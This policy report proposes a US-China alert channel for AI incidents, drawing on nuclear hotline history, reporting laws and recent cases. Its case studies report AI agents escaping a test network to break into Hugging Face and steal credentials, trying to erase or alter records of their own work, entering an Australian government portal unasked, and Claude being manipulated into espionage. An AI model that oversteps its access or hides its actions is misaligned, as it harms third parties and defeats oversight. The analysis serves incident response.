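- In 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, neither the US defence secretary nor the country's top general could reach his counterpart.
- In February 2023, after a US Air Force fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace, China's defence minister refused the defence secretary's call.

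The Chinese Defence Ministry explained the last refusal by saying that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Freeman and McFarland offer several deeper reasons. Beijing suspects that if Washington can rely on a hotline to defuse incidents, it will keep sending ships and aircraft close to China. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick reassuring call would waste that chance. Finally, junior Chinese officials have little authority. They could be accused of foreign influence if they spoke to the Americans before the leadership had settled on a position, so they wait, sometimes for days.

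The two American writers infer most of this from Chinese publications and the pattern of events, and the reasons for Beijing's silence do not all call for the same remedy. Better equipment will not help if Beijing keeps silent to gain leverage, but a written channel could help if nobody on duty is allowed to speak. Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text line on which a junior officer can confirm to the sender that a warning has arrived without replying to it.

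One call did succeed, in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley used the defence line to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis before the US election. Beijing had feared an attack and wanted reassurance, and people in Track 2 talks had already passed its worries on to the Pentagon. The Belgrade case is less encouraging for AI. Clinton was trying to explain an accident, but people had died and Jiang did not want to hear the explanation. An American official who called to say that a company's model had escaped, as in the invented incident at the Chinese cloud provider, would be in a similar position.

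### Measuring a bomb together

Rivals have sometimes built ways to check each other's claims. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty was still unratified in 1988 because they could not agree on how to measure an explosion. American officials suspected that Soviet tests exceeded the limit, but they relied on distant seismic sensors, whose readings depend on the rock the waves pass through. The United States wanted to lower a cable into the ground near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements.

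The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American explosion on 17 August 1988, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each side could compare the two methods on the same blast, at a test site it had previously known only from a distance. In 1990 the governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December.

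*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for joint work on AI and adds an older one. In the early 1960s Washington shared with Moscow the basic design of the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons, just as the experiment could measure the size of a blast without sharing the design of the bomb. Testing an AI model's hacking ability is harder to separate from secrets, because a good test contains the attacks that the test's makers are worried about.

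### What carries over to AI

Officials are more likely to answer a line they already use. The risk reduction centres handle messages every day, and White House staff tested the voice line to Moscow daily, which may partly explain why Painter could say that it "is always answered". American and Russian forces in Syria regularly used their own line to keep out of each other's way. Routine use does not guarantee that a line will stay open, however. North and South Korea also talk daily on theirs, until a period of tension interrupts it. Godek and Elmgren conclude in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that US-China dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments get something practical from them. They cite the agreement under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. The 2015 cyber dialogue had a reasonably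 narrow subject and, for a year, regular meetings, but it did not survive a change of president in Washington.

Specialists disagree about how much trust a hotline needs. Dembosky thinks any hotline will fail without some trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), argues that an AI alert system needs only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Past cases partly support both views. Washington and Moscow trusted each other very little in 1963 and still built a line that has lasted. But in 2016 the Americans had no reason to believe the answer they got, so a fast channel did not help. Without trust, a channel can still deliver facts the receiver can check, such as the address of an attacking machine, but it is much less useful for a denial offered without evidence.

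The nuclear comparison is weakest on control. Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded the weapons they were discussing, so each could say what his forces were doing and order them to stop. Private companies run most frontier models, and an American president might learn from Beijing that a model had escaped. The 1967 war is a better guide here than the missile crisis. Johnson was passing on assurances about Israel, which he did not command, and when events contradicted him, Kosygin took it as a sign of bad faith. An official who repeats a company's first, mistaken account of an AI incident would also risk seeming to act in bad faith. A closer precedent in this respect may be the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which requires governments to report accidents at civilian plants as well as military ones.

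The defence line between Washington and Beijing also needs 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and the people who answer existing lines would struggle to judge what an AI incident means. CERTs are better placed because they already deal with private networks and can read log files. But a US CERT can pass on only what it has been told, and Lim and Kok noted in September that the proposed alert system had no role for the companies.

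## What recent AI cyber incidents show about who needs to be warned

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to work out that it had an incident to report. Similar timelines exist for other incidents since 2025. With these timelines, we can check what information a US-China channel would have had to carry and who could have sent the first message.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

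OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on an isolated network, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in the test reached the public internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems, read credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no outsider could have recognised its behaviour.

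Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, through an automated system that uses a language model to sort security warnings. The company then had AI agents work through a log of more than 17,000 events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible when it published a notice on 16 July and said it had gone to law enforcement. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reports that the FBI knew of the break-in before OpenAI noticed it.

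OpenAI learned of the incident from the notice and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a test run, but nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

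The two companies had therefore been in touch for three days before either realised they were investigating the same event. A few credentials and a server name were enough to establish the connection. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the most useful message on 16 July would have been a short list of such traces, with a request that American labs search their logs for them. The channel Bessent described, limited to warnings about a country's own models, would have carried no warning until 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

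OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test and advised that the run could continue. In early July, agents overloaded a shared server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed some of the problems and resumed its tests on 7 July, a day before the escape. The company now accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A foreign government would have had little use for any of these warnings at the time, and OpenAI would have had little reason to send them.

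Outsiders still cannot check the whole account. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI for the logs and called its 31 August reply "insufficient" because it did not include them. OpenAI did work with two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an independent assessment of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own work, so even a government that obtained the logs would want somebody to examine them before relying on them.

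### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the Hugging Face intrusion on 24 July. It did not yet know that another OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government system.

That system was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with aggregate figures on health spending. The agent was researching spending on medicines. When the site refused its requests, the agent got into non-public areas, read files there and wrote other files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. The government said the agent had not reached personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the data as "not particularly sensitive" and was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

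Accounts of the date of the breach differ. The AI Incident Database gives 18 June, while ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave 18 July. June is more likely because OpenAI's account, as summarised by EconoTimes, also places the breach in that month.

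OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. If the June date is right, that was twelve weeks after the intrusion. Officials did not feel confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese made the breach public two days later, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained about the delay and how OpenAI had notified the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that Canberra was also responsible for some of the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were also potentially compromised.

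A working channel would have helped with the last part of this by replacing the generic address with a named contact, and engineers from both sides could have spoken on the first day instead of the twelfth. It could not have helped during the twelve weeks before the email, because Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion and had no reason to ask. Australia is also a close American ally, and a Chinese ministry might well have taken longer to decide whether to believe such an email from an American company.

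Companies also have legal reasons to be slow to issue warnings. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and a company in that position will want its lawyers to read a notice before it goes out. One answer is to make reporting compulsory. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company would support this. The committee also wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents, which would help when a company is reluctant to do so.

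On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting within a set time. The government did not release the review's findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such cases. Other governments therefore cannot learn from the review why Australian agencies missed the intrusion.

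### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic was the first to notice a cyber espionage campaign that used its Claude model, and the suspected attacker was a government. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and reported it about two months later, in November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main source on the case. The attackers had manipulated Claude into spying on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) notes that they got into a small number of them.

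Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the work, and it attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The evidence for the first finding is stronger, because the attackers used Anthropic's own service and the company could see what they asked Claude to do. Anthropic had to infer who the attackers worked for, and outsiders have to take much of that inference on trust.

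The security staff of the targeted organisations most needed a warning in September. Anthropic said it spent about ten days investigating, during which it closed accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Warning Beijing at that stage would have been a mistake. If the attribution was right, the warning would have revealed Anthropic's findings to the campaign's sponsor, and the attackers could have changed their methods before the victims had secured their networks. Washington could have protested later, as it did to Moscow in 2016, and would probably have received a similar denial.

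The same kind of record would be valuable to Beijing if the targets were Chinese. Suppose a criminal gang had used Claude against banks in Shanghai. Anthropic would have held the account details and the list of targets, and neither government would have had a reason to protect the gang. The channel would have needed a way to get that information from an American company to Chinese banks within a day or so.

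### Attacks that use Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November, Bessent said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. His remark is weak evidence on its own. The Reuters story carried by AsiaOne names no model, victim or date, and quotes only the word "dangerous" from his claim. Bessent was also arguing that American labs should keep their lead, which is a reason to want better support before basing policy on his claim.

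At least one documented case fits what Bessent described. In July 2025 Ukraine's national CERT reported an attack on government officials with malware it called LAMEHUG. The malware used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write some of its commands. The CERT linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached Qwen through the online service of Hugging Face, an American company that was therefore better placed than Alibaba to see the requests.

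The Ukrainian case supports the narrow claim that attackers use Chinese models. It offers no sign that the Chinese government or Alibaba took part, and it does not show how common the practice is, which would be hard to measure. Much of what is publicly known about misuse concerns American models whose developers can monitor their customers' accounts. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and hacking groups, attaches 37 group labels to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, but nobody can compile a comparable list for an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computers.

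If Washington wants Beijing's help with such attacks, investigators will usually learn more from malware samples, the network addresses of the attacking machines and the names of any hosting companies than from the model's developer. US and Chinese officials proposed exchanging malware samples and such addresses in 2016, before their cyber dialogue lapsed.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its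 outage, but the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That rush also followed the discovery of the PHP flaws in October.

A suspicious official could still have seen a pattern, because the outages overlapped with the new American chip restrictions and ended two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The American government was the most likely to misread these events, but there is no public sign that it did.

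A bare denial from Beijing through a channel that week would have added little, because Washington could learn more from the engineers at Microsoft or the aviation agency. Beijing needed to know whether Washington suspected China. For the grounded flights, Washington could easily have answered that with a message that engineers had found an ordinary cause. A similar message about the NSA would have been harder to send, because intelligence agencies do not like to tell rivals when their systems are down.

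### Who held the facts

The last column of the table supposes that a foreign government's own systems, or those of its companies, had been hit.

| Case | Source of danger | Delay before notice | Who held the key facts | What a foreign government would have needed in the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude, 2025 | A state, in Anthropic's judgement | About ten days of investigation and notices; two months to the public | Anthropic | The names of the targets in its country and signs of intrusion to look for |
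| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents exceeding their instructions | Nine days from the first break-in to the victim; ten to the public | Hugging Face had the traces and OpenAI knew about the test | The source of the attack and confirmation that it had stopped |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An agent exceeding its instructions | Twelve weeks to the government; fourteen to the public | OpenAI | Which systems the agent entered, what it read or changed, and the flaw it used |
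| Malicious software using Qwen, July 2025 | Hackers whom Ukraine linked to Russia | Not known | Ukraine's CERT and the company hosting the model | Samples of the software and the addresses it contacted |
| US outages, November 2026 | Faults and maintenance, with no evidence of attack | Most failures were visible at once | The companies and agencies affected | The cause, and whether the other government suspected an attack |

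In most of these cases, company staff or a CERT held the useful facts, and engineers could usually act on them first. But the old hotlines connected leaders and defence ministries. A president could do little about a stolen password in the first hour, but might have to stop a military response if officials had mistaken the intrusion for an attack. The cases therefore suggest a need for both quick exchanges of technical details between incident teams and a short political reassurance for the few events that might start a crisis.

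The right company to ask is not always obvious. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described further cases in which outside testers were running the models. During British safety tests, models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. In other tests, the AI companies and the testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and had different expectations of how the work would run. If one of those hacking attempts had reached a Chinese network, Beijing might have traced it to a testing firm or a British government body, and a question to Washington would have gone to the wrong government.

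### What the companies have not disclosed

Most of these dates come from the companies whose models were involved, and those companies have not always volunteered them. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged a day after the report that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that some OpenAI employees had known for weeks. Outsiders could find this case because the agents wrote on a public website, and they would have had no such trail in a private network.

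OpenAI has since become more open. It announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally and disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October its public list had grown to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of the 19 happened in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later. In one that it rated "critical", an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not publicly name the government. It may have told that government privately, but other governments with similar websites cannot tell from the disclosure whether the data was theirs.

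Every accident described here involved an American developer. This is weak evidence that Chinese models behave better, because a Chinese company might report an accident only to a regulator, or not at all. Qiao and colleagues found that few countries have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, in a report to which Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed. A fair comparison of the two countries would need a separate search, in Chinese, of company notices, security bulletins and court records.

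## Design of an AI incident alert: thresholds, messages and staffing

A warning about an escaped American model would have to pass through at least four organisations: the developer, a US agency, a Chinese agency and the Chinese victim. OpenAI's late email to a generic Australian address shows how easily such a warning can stall, even between allies. No published design covers the whole route, but several cover parts of it. Together they suggest seven steps:

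1. A company or its victim notices that an AI system has done something it should not have.
2. The company reports the event to its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the event meets the notification threshold, the agreed test of whether they must tell the other side.
4. The point of contact sends a short message in a fixed format.
5. A person at the other end acknowledges it.
6. Engineers in the two countries ask and answer questions.
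7. The governments agree that the danger is over, and later review what went wrong.

NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as formal notice to a designated government body and information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions. By these definitions, a company's notice to its government is reporting, while the engineers' questions are closer to information sharing. Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue in which participants would agree on definitions and notification procedures in advance and hold the review afterwards.

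The decision to notify is the hardest step to agree on. According to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026), Washington proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, a category so broad that it might include almost any break-in at a bank. EconoTimes reported on a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries share neither criteria for when an incident warrants notice nor an understanding of how to respond. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also called for a way to define urgent safety concerns.

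### Eight questions for deciding when to warn another country

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed set of criteria in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They reviewed the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's law on frontier AI (SB 53), and emergency rules from fields such as nuclear safety, public health, aviation and banking. They kept criteria that mattered to the decision, had a precedent and would work with limited information. The resulting flowchart has three outcomes: escalate (mobilise other governments), alert (pass on information or offer help), and no international action.

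The last column of the table applies the questions to the hypothetical break-in at the Chinese cloud provider, as officials in Beijing might see it after an hour.

| Question | If the answer is yes | The invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did an AI system help to cause the event? | Continue; if unsure, keep the case open and investigate | Probably, given the intruder's speed |
| 2. Is this kind of system within the rules? | Continue; the framework excludes no field, even the military | Yes |
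| 3. Does the event meet an immediate trigger? | Escalate | Unknown |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Judge the related events together | None known |
| 5. Has it caused severe harm? | Escalate | Not yet |
| 6. Does containing it require action in other countries? | Escalate | Yes, because the traffic comes from abroad |
| 7. Would permanent harm in one country affect others? | Escalate | Not reached |
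| 8. Was it a near miss that others could learn from? | Alert | Not reached |

Three events trigger an alert immediately: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's parameters, when nobody has confirmed that the thief is contained; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. None requires proof of harm, because a developer may recognize the danger long before any damage is visible. International health rules similarly require governments to report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza, however few people are ill.

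In the invented incident, the Californian company would meet the last trigger from the moment it noticed the escape until it confirmed that it could stop the model. If it stopped the model before reporting, the trigger would no longer apply, even though stolen Chinese passwords might still be on a rented machine. Question 6 would cover that case, because only the Chinese provider can replace the passwords.

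The threshold for harm that has already happened is level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Smaller events can together meet the threshold if they share a cause. The suggested window for counting them together is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar way of using AI and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. With a 30-day window, staff could have linked the suspicious traffic at OpenAI on 27 June with the escape on 8 July if they had recognised a common cause.

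Permanent harm gets its own measure, *D*, the fraction of the original state that nobody can restore. It runs from 0, when everything is recoverable, to 1, when nothing is. Officials estimate it separately for four tasks: stopping the process, regaining control, repairing the technical system and repairing wider effects such as lost public trust. Gomez and colleagues also give a formula for total impairment:

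*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

Here *C* is the cost per affected party, *N* is the number of parties and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. If an incident costs each of 10,000 customers $100, half the harm is permanent, and recovery costs $2 million, the total is $2.5 million. Officials would rarely know these figures on the first night, so the initial decision uses only a worst-case estimate of *D*.

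The researchers then ran ten documented incidents, and altered versions of them, through the flowchart. They found that rules tend to miss incidents if they require confirmed harm, treat each event separately or use legal wording that nobody can test under time pressure. They also found that a Russian disinformation campaign had produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors had to find it, so company reports alone would be a poor guide to what states are doing.

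This exercise is better for finding gaps than for measuring accuracy, because the researchers chose the incidents and applied their own criteria. They deliberately left the threshold values adjustable, which suits a framework for many countries, but Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate specific values.

### What companies must tell their own governments

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law under which an AI company would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the company might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident,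 even if it did no damage.

The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovery. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause and require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards. Ortega modelled these powers on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would exclude both the Hugging Face intrusion and the invented incident. Ortega notes, however, that companies could also write such cases for internal use.

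Existing laws give companies very different amounts of time.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Various events at a plant | One to 24 hours, depending on the event |
| Ortega's proposal | An event that weakens a national security case | 24 hours after discovery |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
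| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | Five days |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |

A company's duty to report depends on the law's definitions as well as its deadlines. Under California's law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Nobody is hurt in the invented incident, so the Californian company might have no duty to report it.

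Shorter deadlines would not have helped much at Hugging Face either, because reporting deadlines usually run from discovery. OpenAI made a public disclosure about a day after it connected its test to the break-in. Ortega's definition might have produced an earlier report if it had applied to models in testing and OpenAI had claimed in writing that its test network was closed. The agent that reached the internet in late May would have weakened that claim.

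*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines on emergencies at generative AI services. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. They divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Separate rules on network incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other operators four hours.

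Zhang and colleagues want Chinese developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. They compare these commitments to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Such commitments could help the two governments agree on which models deserve special attention, but an alert also needs terms that both sides understand. China's four-level scale does not match Gomez and colleagues' five-level scale or California's definition of catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A message that gives the number of machines affected is easier to interpret than one that reports a "level 2" incident.

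### The nuclear convention of 1986

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident avoids the problem of matching severity scales. Gomez and colleagues point out that the duty to notify depends on whether radiation could cross a border, however severe the accident is at home. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement until Swedish technicians had detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted the convention five months after the accident, and both the United States and China have joined it. The seven-level scale for nuclear accidents was introduced four years later to inform the public.

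A government must "forthwith" tell the countries that might be affected what happened, when and where. It then supplies further details as they become available, including the likely cause, the expected course of the release and any protective measures. It must also answer questions from affected countries as far as is reasonably practicable. Each member names a contact that others can reach at any hour. The convention's list of facilities covers every kind of reactor but not nuclear weapons, so governments can choose whether to report a nuclear weapons accident.

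A similar rule for AI might require a government to send a warning when an AI system run from its territory has entered, or may have entered, a computer in the other country without permission. Officials could apply this rule in the first hours of an incident, when they may know where a machine is but not what the damage will cost. But an intruder, unlike a radiation leak, can hide its origin by routing traffic through several countries. Break-ins across borders are also far more common than nuclear accidents, so a rule this broad would produce many more messages.

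### The invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose that both governments have adopted this rule, and that either may also send a question when it suspects a foreign AI system.

| Beijing time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The Chinese provider's staff notice the intruder and begin saving logs. |
| 03:00 | The provider sends its regulator the addresses of the rented machines and examples of the intruder's commands. |
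| 03:30 | Beijing's duty officer sends Washington a question with these traces attached. |
| 03:40 | The American duty officer acknowledges the question, without saying who is responsible. |
| 04:00 | Washington asks AI companies to search their logs and asks its own agencies whether the operation is theirs. |
| 05:30 | The Californian company finds one of the addresses in its test logs. It stops the run ten minutes later. |
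| 06:00 | Washington sends its first alert. |
| 08:00 | Engineers compare lists of stolen passwords, and the provider replaces them. |
| 18:00 | Washington sends a fuller account, including what its agencies have replied. |
| Third day | Neither side has seen new activity for 48 hours, so they close the case. |
| Within a month | Both sides review the incident. |

These times assume that almost everything goes well. The 90-minute log search is especially optimistic, given that OpenAI took four days to connect its test with Hugging Face's public notice. But nobody had sent OpenAI a list of addresses to search for, and a targeted search is much easier than working out how an unfamiliar incident might involve your company.

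The search starts because Beijing asks a question, which it could not do on a channel limited to warnings about a government's own models. The acknowledgement at 03:40 is also useful, even though it contains no explanation, because Beijing learns from it that someone is looking for one. Beijing then has a reason to wait before treating the intrusion as an American attack.

### What the first message should contain

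The first alert should be short enough to send before anyone has the full story. EU network security rules allow for this by asking for an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 and a final report within a month. Logogram suggests that Washington and Beijing could base a template on existing forms, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. At 06:00, Washington's message might look like this, with times in universal time, eight hours behind Beijing:

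| Field | Entry | Risk to the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number | First alert, no. 14, answering Beijing's question no. 9 | None |
| Contact | The duty desk and a named engineer | Very little |
| Event | An AI agent left a test network and entered outside computers | Admits a company's failure |
| Time | First known activity 15:10; last 21:40 | Shows how long the company failed to notice |
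| Status | The company has stopped the run and is looking for copies | Damages trust if it proves wrong |
| Systems entered | Eleven addresses at the Chinese provider | Gives an eavesdropper a list of weak targets |
| Traces | Addresses of the rented machines and names of files left behind | Hints at what the sender can detect |
| Accounts | Names of accounts with stolen passwords, but no passwords | Helps an attacker until the provider replaces them |
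| Flaw used | Name of the product and a temporary protection | Points attackers to a flaw that may have no patch |
| Suspected cause | Error in the test system; medium confidence | Admits fault |
| Government role | Not yet confirmed | A false denial would discredit later messages |
| Request | Replace the passwords and keep the logs | None |

The entries on the systems, accounts and flaw would help an attacker most. Washington could encrypt them and send them separately to a Chinese CERT, so that fewer officials see them. Beijing's political leaders do not need these details to understand that the intrusion was an accident.

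Admissions of fault are harder to remove, because an explanation of an accident usually includes one. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a rule in aviation requires investigators to work to prevent accidents without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues consider that rule essential to getting enough reports of near misses. Washington and Beijing could adopt a similar clause, but a Chinese customer might still sue the company, or a politician might denounce it.

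Washington should list the government's role as unconfirmed until its agencies have answered, even though officials will want to deny involvement quickly. A denial that later proves false could make Beijing doubt every other entry.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A low alert threshold catches more real incidents but also produces more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose American companies report 1,000 strange events a year to their government, and ten of them are intrusions that Beijing needs to know about. With a high threshold, the government would alert Beijing only after confirming harm, while with a low threshold it would do so whenever an intrusion was plausible.

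| | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents reported | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Real incidents missed | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms among the other 990 events | 10 (about 1%) | 99 (10%) |
| Total messages | 14 | 108 |
| Share of messages that are real | 29% | 8% |

The broad rule catches five more incidents but also raises 89 more false alarms. It is worth having if missing one incident does more harm than about 18 false alarms. That seems likely for an intrusion that might start a military crisis. But more than nine in ten of the broad rule's messages would be false alarms, and staff who see that many may stop taking the messages seriously.

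The two governments could reduce this problem by using the broad rule for engineers and a stricter one for senior officials. A technical desk could handle 108 messages a year, or about two a week, and the regular traffic would keep its staff in practice. Senior officials would hear only about incidents that the engineers could not explain within a few hours, or that had already caused severe harm.

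Logogram also proposes different tiers of use, but its definition of an incident is closer to the strict rule. The event must endanger life or property and require an "urgent large-scale response". Clearly hostile acts that investigators have attributed to a state would go through another channel. Both limits make the alert channel easier to negotiate, but nobody could have applied them to the invented incident at 03:30, when the scale of the damage and the identity of the intruder were unknown. They would work better as reasons to move a case to another channel later.

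### Authentication, translation, staffing and drills

A forged alert could start a crisis, so the receiver must be able to verify who sent it. A digital signature is one standard way to do this. Each office creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to the other side in person. The sender's computer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, and the receiver's computer checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the message. Serial numbers prevent an attacker from reusing an old alert, and calling back on a separate line offers some protection if someone has stolen the key. Staff on that call can no longer rely on recognising a voice alone, because AI can imitate it.

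The equipment should also be separate from the agencies' ordinary networks, where an intruder might read or block an alert. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient communications system that would help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating.

Fixed fields reduce the amount of text to translate, but the two sides still need a glossary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI *anquan* incident" could describe either an accident or an attack. Each government could write in its own language, as Washington and Moscow do on their hotline, and attach an unofficial translation. If the two versions differed, the original would be authoritative. Giving times in universal time would prevent confusion over dates, since 02:00 on Tuesday in Beijing is still Monday afternoon in Washington.

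Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays and training raise that to five or six. The desk probably needs two people at a time, one who can read computer logs and one who can handle the diplomacy and the language, so each country would need about a dozen staff. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a similar pairing of senior officials and technical experts for the AI talks. Duty officers would also need written permission to acknowledge messages and send basic technical facts without first contacting a minister.

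Drills should test the whole route, because a daily test message can show only that the equipment works. One government could invent an intrusion and send false traces, which the other would have to match with records planted at a participating company. Both sides could then measure how long it took to acknowledge the message, find the company and return a useful answer. The message type would identify the exchange as a drill so that nobody mistook it for a real attack.

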